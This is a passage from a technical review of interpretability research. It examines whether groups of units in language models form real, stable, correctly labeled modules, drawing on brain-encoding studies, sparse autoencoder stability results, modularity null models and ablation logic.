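*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) linked groups of neurons to brain networks. The team is different from the one behind NeuroCogMap, whose first author is also named Sun. They used BERT, an older language model with 9,216 neurons by their count, and three generations of Llama with 131,072 neurons each. As in the ICA studies, a neuron was one number in the output of a layer's MLP.

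The team used dictionary learning to summarize the neurons' activity during a story as 64 recurring patterns over time. This method resembles ICA, but it describes each neuron with only a few patterns and does not require the patterns to be independent. The team then grouped the neurons by the pattern with the largest weight in each neuron's description, which gave an average of 144 neurons per group in BERT and 2,048 in Llama. The patterns accounted for only about 60% of the variance in BERT's neurons and 50% in Llama's.

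The brain data came from 59 people who listened to one story. For each person, the team fitted every voxel's signal as a weighted sum of the 64 patterns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They then tested which weights were consistent across people to produce a brain map for each pattern, and compared these maps with the 17 networks of Yeo and colleagues.

The lateral visual, language, default mode, working memory, auditory, salience, frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks appeared most often. The default mode network, among other roles, helps connect a story to what came before. Sensorimotor and limbic networks appeared less often. All four models gave similar results, but most patterns matched several networks at once, so the groups are not counterparts of single brain networks. One Llama 3 pattern, for example, was associated with higher activity in the language network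 and two salience networks, and lower activity in the lateral visual network.

In the newer models, more patterns shared exactly the same set of networks, and Llama 3's patterns involved fewer networks. Sun and colleagues conclude that better models strike a better balance between diverse behaviour and consistent specialization. As evidence, they cite the patterns associated with higher lateral visual and lower language activity. The pairwise correlations between these patterns had a standard deviation of 0.21 in BERT, 0.18 in Llama 1, 0.16 in Llama 2 and 0.02 in Llama 3. But Llama 3 had only three such patterns, and so three correlations. Four models that differ in size, design and training data are also too few to show that quality caused the change.

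The brain maps need a stronger test. The team scored the encoding models on the same recordings it used to fit them. In ordinary regression, 64 patterns of pure noise would account for about 20% of the variance in a recording of 320 images, though the penalty in the team's regression reduces this. Consistency across 59 people rules out most chance matches with individual brains, but everyone heard the same story, so a pattern that happened to follow the speaker's loudness would match the auditory cortex in every listener. The team acknowledges that the method needs testing on more recordings.

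### Predicting the cortex from NeuroCogMap's parcels

For NeuroCogMap's encoding model, Sun and colleagues took recordings of eight people listening to autobiographical stories and averaged the signal within each of 100 cortical parcels from the Schaefer atlas. They used ridge regression to predict these signals from the activity of Gemma2-2B's 270 parcels, then tested the model on a held-out story, *Where There's Smoke*. The table shows correlations averaged over ten language-related cortical parcels.

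| Predictors | What they contain | Mean r |
|---|---|---|
| WordRate | the pace of the words | 0.123 |
| Word2Vec | a fixed list of numbers for each word | 0.158 |
| BERT | activity of an older language model | 0.219 |
| Language Context | Gemma2-2B's activity, without parcels | 0.361 |
| Language Standard | Gemma2-2B's activity, without parcels | 0.367 |
| NeuroCogMap | activity of the 270 parcels | 0.407 |

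Timing alone and word content alone predict poorly, so neither is likely to explain most of the result. The parcels have a smaller advantage over Gemma2-2B's ungrouped activity. Based on the squared correlations, the parcels explain about 17% of the variance and the best baseline about 13%. The difference was statistically significant across the ten cortical parcels, but this test does not show whether it would hold for other stories or listeners.

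The gain could also come from something other than the grouping. The parcels combine features from all 26 layers, while the ungrouped activity has 2,304 values, the width of a single layer. The ungrouped regression would also be harder to fit well because it has far more predictors. The team used several time-shifted copies of each predictor to allow for delayed blood flow. Four copies, for instance, would give 1,080 predictors for the 270 parcels and 9,216 for the ungrouped activity, while six hours of recording at one image every two seconds gives only 10,800 images. A fairer baseline would compress the activity of all the layers into 270 numbers with a standard method such as principal component analysis.

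Prediction was most accurate in the default mode, frontoparietal control and salience networks, and less accurate in primary sensory systems. The largest gains over the best baseline were in regions of the default mode network: 0.268 in a left parietal region, 0.190 and 0.113 in two right temporal regions, and 0.174 in both a left prefrontal and a left temporal region. Some of these five regions probably lie outside the ten language-related parcels, where the average gain was 0.04. If all five were among the ten, the other five would have to score about 0.10 below the baseline on average, which would be hard to reconcile with a significant overall gain.

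The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where ten people made pairs of choices to win rewards. The team described each trial to the model in text. The parcels predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.344 for the best baseline and 0.339 for BERT.

### Whether the descriptions match

Sun and colleagues then asked whether the model parcels that best predict a cortical region also have a function similar to that region's. They gave each region a short description based on Neurosynth, a database that links brain locations to terms in published studies. For each region, they ranked the model parcels by how well they predicted it, and compared the region's description with those of the top ten and bottom ten parcels.

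The top ten were more similar than the bottom ten in most brain systems. The difference was clearest in the dorsal attention, salience, frontoparietal control and default mode networks, and weaker in the somatomotor and limbic networks. But the bottom ten may include parcels that a personal story hardly activates, such as those for computer code. Their descriptions would poorly match almost any region involved in following a story. A stricter test would compare the top ten's descriptions with the wrong cortical regions as well as the right one.

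The team's last test comes closer to this by checking whether cortical regions with similar descriptions are best predicted by model parcels that also have similar descriptions. The test covered three networks in each hemisphere. The correlation was 0.774 in the right frontoparietal control network (P = 3.1 × 10⁻⁸) but only 0.225 in the left default mode network (P = 0.047). In the right salience network it was 0.473 (P = 0.054), and the other three were weaker.

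The team says it corrected for the six comparisons. If 0.047 is the uncorrected value, it is not significant after correction, because the second-smallest of six P values would have to be below about 0.017. The pairs are also not independent, since each of the nine regions appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one unusual region can affect many pairs. The evidence for matching descriptions is therefore good in one network and uncertain in the rest.

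One example pairs the default mode network's role in episodic memory with a model parcel for recalling entities. This parcel was the best predictor of the region, with a correlation of 0.455. The team hand-picked its examples to cover different brain systems, so they illustrate the method but don't test it.

### Predictions from semantic features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted SAE features by the kind of information they carry before comparing them with the brain. GPT-4 assigned each feature to a category based on the text that most activates it, and two people checked a sample. They predicted activity in the language network of eight listeners, using the same public recordings as NeuroCogMap but leaving out six or seven stories at a time. The next table shows results for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, with a comparison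 based on ratings of individual words.

| Predictors | Mean r |
|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features | 0.285 |
| Syntactic features | 0.127 |
| Features related to predicting the next word | 0.087 |
| Features for the form of words | 0.019 |
| Random features, same number as semantic | 0.198 |
| Random features, same total variance as semantic | 0.213 |
| Ratings of words for concreteness, emotion and social content | 0.194 |

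(These correlations should not be compared directly with NeuroCogMap's, because averaging over a cortical parcel removes noise that remains in single voxels.)

The semantic features clearly outperform the random ones, so choosing features by meaning helps. But the better random set accounts for more than half as much variance as the semantic set. Four context-independent ratings per word do about as well as thousands of random features. Much of the match between models and brains can therefore come from simple properties of the words.

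Guo and colleagues next divided the semantic features into five subcategories: concreteness, events, emotion, social content and space. They used three earlier programmes of brain research to identify which of five brain regions each subcategory should predict best, and marked ten of the 25 possible pairings in advance. Seven pairings were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten marked, compared with about three expected by chance (p = 0.007).

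This is better evidence about meaning than a high overall score, because the team predicted where each kind of content should matter. But the effects are small. The strongest correlation, for concreteness in the posterior temporal cortex, was 0.141, or about 2% of the variance. The results also need checking, because the team describes eight predicted combinations as part of the significant pattern but reports that only six predicted combinations passed.

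### Which features carry the prediction

A high score can depend on only a few of the features in a group. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) looked for those features in Gemma2-2B, which NeuroCogMap used for its brain comparison. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, each repeated three times. For each voxel, one regression selected an average of 18 features, and a ridge regression then estimated their weights. The team always included surprisal, which is high when the model gives the words a low probability.

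Adding features to surprisal did not significantly improve prediction in the middle frontal gyrus, one of the five language regions studied, but it did help in temporal regions. A model parcel could therefore predict frontal activity because it responds to unexpected words, regardless of its label. NeuroCogMap's comparison did not include surprisal as a baseline, so it cannot rule this out.

The team used an SAE that learns its features in order, from general ones that roughly approximate the model's activity to specialized ones that add detail. The features that best predicted the language network came mostly from the first 128, which make up 0.4% of the total. This kind of match gives little support for detailed parcel labels, because broad features may account for most of the predictive accuracy.

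One of the two features selected most often in the language network was active only on the first token of a sentence. The team averaged each feature over the whole sentence, so this feature's value fell as the number of tokens rose. For example, an activation of 10 on the first token averages 1.0 over 10 tokens and 0.5 over 20. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens generally contained rarer words that the model had split into pieces. The feature helped predict brain activity because its average indirectly measured word frequency, a link that the text activating it would not reveal.

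The study also complicates the idea of matching each group of units to its own brain network. Features selected for one voxel predicted voxels in other language regions almost as well (a score of 0.50) as other voxels in the same region (0.51). Guo and colleagues found differences between regions, but the two results are compatible if the regions share most features and differ slightly in how strongly they respond to each kind of content.

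Lepori and colleagues also found a case where features do seem to indicate what part of the brain does. They started with a cluster of voxels that responded reliably to sentences but did not fit the two main patterns known from earlier work. Its features concerned people, relationships and emotions. The team then searched the whole left hemisphere for other voxels with the same profile. In the five people who had more than three such voxels, 143 of 178 (80%) lay in an area associated with thinking about other people's minds (theory of mind). Of the 86 voxels that the same features predicted well but that had a different profile, only 20 (23%) lay there. The search did not use location within the hemisphere, so this result independently supports the interpretation. However, the team had not run a theory-of-mind localizer on these volunteers, and the profile did not appear clearly in the other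 three.

### What random groupings would show

Good prediction cannot by itself show that a model's parcels are the right units, because other combinations of their activity can predict equally well. Suppose a brain signal is 3P + Q, where P and Q are the activity of two parcels. Using P + Q and P − Q as the predictors instead gives the same prediction, because 2(P + Q) + (P − Q) = 3P + Q. The regression's accuracy depends on the information in the whole set of predictors, and each predictor need not be meaningful on its own.

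The most direct control would be to randomly reassign NeuroCogMap's features among its 270 parcels, keeping each parcel's size and mix of layers. Researchers would then recalculate the parcels' activity and refit the encoding model, repeating the whole procedure perhaps 100 times. If the random groupings also scored about 0.41, the advantage over ungrouped activity would not depend on which features are grouped together. If they all scored well below that, grouping similar features would have helped.

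None of the four studies reports this test. NeuroCogMap used a similar control, random clusters, to check its labels, but not as a baseline for predicting the cortex. Guo and colleagues used random feature sets to test whether a category of features matters, not whether the features are grouped correctly. Lepori and colleagues compared their results with features taken from the wrong sentences. This shows that the match depends on what the person heard, but any sensible grouping of the right features would pass this control. AlKhamissi and colleagues did compare localized language units with random units, and found no significant advantage for the localized units when they selected 1% of the model.

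Random groupings may also be too easy to beat. If the groups are large, their averages will all resemble the average of the whole model, giving the regression little distinct information to use. Researchers should therefore also try other reasonable groupings, such as clusters based on different texts or a different number of parcels. If several of these predict brain activity equally well but group the features differently, researchers cannot use the brain data to choose between them.

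To test a label, researchers need stimuli that separate the proposed function from the words that usually accompany it. For the entity-recall parcel, they could compare passages that reintroduce a character by name with passages that use only "she" or "he". If the parcel still predicts activity in the memory region when no name appears, recall becomes a more likely explanation than a shared response to names.

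## How far the modules and their labels can be trusted

A claim that a model has an arithmetic module can be wrong in several ways. The method may have returned a group of units even though the network has no modules. The group may change when researchers repeat the analysis. It may respond to any digits, not just to arithmetic. Or it may respond to arithmetic while other units do the calculation. Each possibility requires a different test, and a group can pass one and fail the others.

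### Is there a module at all?

Modularity maximization can divide a graph into high-scoring modules even when the graph has no real ones. For example, a ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, can be cut into ten stretches of ten nodes. Each stretch contains 9% of the links, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so Q is 10 × (0.09 − 0.01), or 0.80. Yet the ring has no natural borders, and the first cut could go anywhere. Fortunato and Barthélemy note in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but that Q means little unless it is compared with the value for a random graph of the same size.

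A language model could resemble the ring if its activity changed gradually from layer to layer. Neurons would then correlate with those in nearby layers but not with those in distant ones. The algorithm would divide the model into bands of layers even if there were no boundaries between them in the activity itself.

Random links can also produce a high Q. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that this happens by chance. Links in a random graph are always a little denser in some places than in others, and the algorithm searches a huge number of divisions for the one with the highest Q. The effect is larger in sparse graphs. According to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, if every node in a random graph has k links, the highest Q is roughly proportional to 1/√k. Deleting three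 quarters of the links at random would therefore about double it. Many studies delete weak edges before clustering, so they need an equally sparse random graph for comparison.

The usual null model also ignores a constraint on correlations. If A correlates with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. As Betzel points out, the null model shuffles the links into patterns that no set of real signals could produce. Betzel suggests alternatives such as a uniform null model, which assumes that all the signals correlate equally with each other.

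### Real modules that the algorithm misses

Fortunato and Barthélemy also found that modularity maximization can miss obvious modules if they are small. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques. A clique is a group in which every node has a link to every other. Each clique here has 5 nodes and therefore 10 links, and a single link joins it to the next clique, which makes 330 links in all. A clique's nodes have 22 link ends between them: 20 from the links inside and 2 from the links to its neighbours. If each clique is its own module,

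$$Q_{\text{single}}=30\left[\frac{10}{330}-\left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right]=0.876$$

Merging neighbours in pairs gives 15 modules, each with 21 links and 44 link ends:

$$Q_{\text{pairs}}=15\left[\frac{21}{330}-\left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right]=0.888$$

The wrong division gets the higher score because the expected number of links between any two cliques under the null model is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73, so the one link between neighbours counts as more than chance. With 20 cliques the expected number would be 1.1, and the true division would score higher. Whether the algorithm can find a clique therefore depends on the size of the rest of the graph, an effect known as the resolution limit.

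The same reasoning applies to weighted graphs. Suppose the nodes in each of two modules have 1% of the total edge weight. Merging the modules raises Q if more than 1% of each module's weight runs to the other, so they stay separate only if almost no weight connects them. If a language model had hundreds of small specialized groups, the algorithm might report a dozen large ones.

*Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that a small module may be a single community or several that the algorithm has merged. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend checking inside each module for smaller communities. If we run the algorithm on a merged pair of cliques by itself, it correctly splits them, with a Q of 0.45. But the algorithm would also split many random graphs, so this second round also needs a null model.

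Another remedy is to multiply the chance term in Q by a resolution parameter, γ. With γ = 1.5, the true division into 30 separate cliques scores 0.859, higher than the 0.855 for pairs of cliques. However, Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low values of γ merge small modules and high values split large ones. If a graph has modules of very different sizes, there may be no value of γ that avoids both errors.

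Changing the algorithm does not necessarily help, since *Modular structure of brain functional networks* reports that several other algorithms have the same limit. The Constant Potts Model, which compares each group with a fixed density of links, avoids the limit under one published definition. But *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that this definition is weak, because a method that returned each connected piece of a graph as one module would also satisfy it. That method would put all 30 cliques in the same module.

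### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for similar results in AI research, where a method returns an explanation of a system that has nothing relevant to explain, such as a network with random weights.

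One of its experiments used 1,000 film reviews to train a simple classifier for each layer of BERT, which had to tell from the activations whether a review was positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers could evidently use information about the words, which survives a pass through random layers.

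Other tasks gave different results. When the classifier identified parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. In another model, Pythia-160M, the raw word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Compared with guessing, the layers would have seemed to supply information that was already in the word vectors.

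A study of modules could use the same test. Researchers would run the whole method on B untrained networks and count how many score at least as high as the trained one. If the count is c, then

$$p=\frac{1+c}{B+1}$$

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. The test can therefore take little compute for small networks and for methods that only need activations.

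Untrained networks are only one kind of null model. Randomizing one block of layers would show whether a module depends on what that block learned, and partly trained copies would show when the module appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This mixes the neurons but keeps all the information, so if the mixed units formed equally clear modules, the individual neurons would have no special role in them.

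### Is it the same module each time?

Different runs of a clustering algorithm can return different modules with the same score. In the ring of cliques, one run could merge clique 1 with 2 and clique 3 with 4, while another merges 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Both divisions have a Q of 0.888, but the adjusted Rand index between them is only 0.41. Repeated runs can still be used to identify the true modules, because nodes from the same clique are grouped together every time and nodes from neighbouring cliques only some of the time. In the plain ring of 100 nodes, the number of runs that group two nodes together would fall smoothly with the distance between them, showing that there are no borders.

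If the units are SAE features, they can also change with the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed and keeping the data and its order the same. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, 30% were shared.

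Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows results for several types of autoencoder. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on each token, HierarchicalTopK trains for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

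| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. The type of autoencoder also helps to explain why some earlier studies found higher overlap. Paulo and Belrose note that those with over 90% overlap used ReLU autoencoders with fewer features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, but it tried only two.

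More training does not completely solve the problem. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

The unstable features also have more in common across runs than comparing them one by one suggests. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the usual threshold they share no features. Yet both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, so each can describe any activation the other can. Gerasimov and colleagues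 found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs covered closely matching spaces.

A module made of features could therefore be more stable than the features themselves, if the whole group covers the same space each time. Researchers could test this by training several autoencoders, grouping each one's features separately, and comparing the spaces the groups cover or their activity. The adjusted Rand index would not work directly, because it needs the same items in both groupings.

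A shared random seed can also create false agreement between autoencoders. Gemma Scope is a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders started from the same seed. If a feature seems to reappear in the next layer, part of the match may come from the shared seed. This matters for any graph whose structural edges are based on comparing feature directions between layers.

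Brain networks have been tested more strictly. Yeo and colleagues found consistent networks in two separate groups of 500 people, whereas the two Pythia autoencoders differed only in their starting weights. But 7 or 17 large networks are easier to reproduce than thousands of small features, so the comparison is not quite fair. Neuroscience results can also depend on who analyzes the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups got different results from the same data and question.

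Researchers make similar choices when they study artificial networks:

- **Inputs.** Clustering two halves of the texts separately tests for luck, but both halves share the same mix of subjects. Using texts from a different source is a stricter test.
- **Number of parcels.** Splitting one parcel in two is a small change if the other borders stay put. It is more worrying if all the borders move when the researcher asks for 280 parcels and not 270.
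- **Unit.** Bhandari and colleagues grouped weight matrices and Han and colleagues compared neurons, and they reached opposite conclusions about cognitive skills.

### Is the label right?

Language models now write most labels for SAE features. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. To score the description, a model reads it alongside new texts and predicts which of them activate the feature. For each feature, Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not. The descriptions scored 0.72 out of 1 on average, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80.

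When a feature is rarely active, a description that scores 0.72 can still fit many texts that don't activate it, just as failure detectors can raise many false alarms when failures are rare. If the feature is active in one text in 20, and the description is right about 72% of the texts that activate it and 72% of those that don't, only about one in eight of the texts that fit the description would activate the feature.

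A label can score highly even if its feature is not reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was labeled as responding to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and this label scored 0.91. The closest match from another seed had a very different label, about punctuation and short words between clauses, which scored only 0.46. On average, though, features that recurred across more seeds had better labels. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, and GPT-5 could distinguish stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

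Labels can also score well when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained new autoencoders, and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

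The labels for the random networks may well be correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word, and "the word 'lion'" would be an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A good score therefore shows that a description predicts which texts activate a feature, but not that the feature does anything the network had to learn.

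Naming a module goes further beyond the evidence than describing a feature, because the name has to cover many features and often refers to a process, such as checking facts, when the evidence is a list of texts. Even if the name fits those texts, using it to interpret new activity requires another step, called reverse inference. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned that brain researchers often took this step without good grounds. They saw activity in a region known for some function and concluded that the person was using that function, although the region might be active for many other reasons.

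Bayes' rule shows how much such activity can tell us. If F means that the function is in use and A means that the region is active, then

$$P(F\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)+P(A\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}$$

Suppose 5% of texts call for a moral judgement, and a model's "moral evaluation" module is active in 90% of those texts and 30% of the rest. When the module is active, the probability that the text calls for a moral judgement is only 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. Poldrack used a database of published brain scans to make a similar calculation for Broca's area, which is known for its role in language. Activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from an assumed 50% to only 69%.

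Some modules support reverse inference better than others. On AlKhamissi and colleagues' artificial sheet, a high response in the language cluster is fair evidence that the input was a sentence rather than a string of non-words. The theory-of-mind cluster responded almost equally to false-belief stories and control stories, so a high response there is hardly any evidence of a false-belief story.

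Reverse inference is easier to check in an artificial network than in a brain. A researcher can run a model on a million varied texts and measure how often a module is active when its labeled function is not needed. The researcher must still decide which texts need that function, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a process such as fact-checking.

### Does the module do what its label says?

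Researchers usually test a module's function by ablating it, but a single ablation can be misleading. Suppose ablating module X gives the results in the middle row of this table.

| | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 90% | 95% |
| Module X ablated | 60% | 93% |
| Module Y ablated | 88% | 65% |

The two rows form a double dissociation, in which damaging X hurts arithmetic more than grammar and damaging Y hurts grammar more than arithmetic. X looks like an arithmetic module, and the result for Y rules out the explanation that arithmetic is simply more fragile, so that almost any damage would hurt it more.

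The test is stronger if researchers choose the units using some tasks and measure the damage on others. If they select neurons because they affect addition and then test them on addition, some difference is almost guaranteed. Han and colleagues avoided this by selecting neurons using one task and testing them on other tasks in the same domain.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that a module's label describes its function correctly. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed why in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a simple chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers fully understand its design. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated the three games as three kinds of behaviour.

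Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Nearly half made no difference to any game, and nearly half stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that the games happen to use differently. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might see this double dissociation and wrongly conclude that the chip had Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

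Other methods from neuroscience were also misleading. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no special role in producing it. Reducing the whole chip's activity to a few patterns revealed real signals, including its clock, but did not explain how the chip processes information.

A label such as "arithmetic" could be wrong in the same way as "Donkey Kong" if the neurons only help to choose between digits. Researchers could check with tasks that need digits but no arithmetic, such as copying a phone number or recalling the year of a battle. If ablating the neurons hurts performance on these tasks as much as on sums, the label is wrong.

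*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more hopeful about artificial networks because researchers have full access to them, can intervene on them however they like, and can easily build null models. It uses a small system to show the value of better interventions. Two parts, A and B, both copy an input X, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
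|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either part alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only single ablations would conclude that neither matters. Keeping only A or only B still gives the right answers, so these tests also can't show which part produces the output. Setting either part to 1 when the input is 0 shows that each can change the output by itself. Large models have similar backup routes, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, so an ablation that does no damage is weak evidence that a module is irrelevant.

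Access to the whole system is not enough, though. Jonas and Kording could also record and remove every transistor in their simulation. We know in advance which intervention will distinguish between the explanations in the small system, but finding the right one in a large model is an open problem. Some interventions create the effect they seem to reveal, by pushing activity along a route the model does not normally use.

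### What each study has tested

The table compares the main studies that looked for groups of units. "Open" means that the results do not settle the question.

| Study and its groups | Is there a module? | Is it stable? | Is the label right? | Does it do what the label says? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues, neurons with similar connections | Planted modules recovered; open for real data | Open | Left to the analyst | Open |
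| Filan and colleagues, weight clusters | Yes in most plain networks, often not in convolutional ones | Scores recur; memberships open | No labels | Open |
| Hod and colleagues, weight and activity clusters | A few clusters matter more than random sets | Open | No labels | No sign of specialization by class |
| Lange and colleagues, similar neurons | Yes, but often near-copies | Depends on the similarity measure | No labels | Open |
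| Liu and colleagues, ICA networks | Good evidence in GPT-2, little in ChatGLM | Recur across texts in GPT-2; random starts open | No labels | Damage, but no known function |
| Nencka and colleagues, outputs active for one field | Yes; random topics gave none | Recognizable in a new run | May reflect vocabulary | Open |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language units | The top 1% always gives a set | Preference holds for new sentences | Good evidence | Large damage, perhaps general |
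| AlKhamissi, Jamaa and colleagues, reasoning and theory-of-mind units | Open | Open | Doubtful | No in the larger test |
| Bhandari and colleagues, weight-matrix communities | Open | Same result at all pruning levels | No match with cognitive categories | Tuning them is no better than tuning random sets |
| Han and colleagues, neurons for four domains | Yes for the highest-scoring neurons; GPT-2 gives a partial control | Same pattern in six models | Similar prompts explain part of it | Yes, but weak for social reasoning |
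| Sun, Zhao and colleagues, neuron groups matched to brains | Open | Similar results in four models | Most groups match several brain networks | Open |
| Sun, Lu and colleagues, NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels | Random groupings untried for brain prediction | Method works on Llama; match between parcels open | Clear brain match in one network | Steering changes behaviour; random parcels untried |

Several entries under stability report that a score or an overall pattern recurred, which is weaker than showing that the same units are grouped together each time. Researchers who group neurons could often check this without new training by clustering the same network again with different texts and random starts, then reporting the adjusted Rand index between the results.
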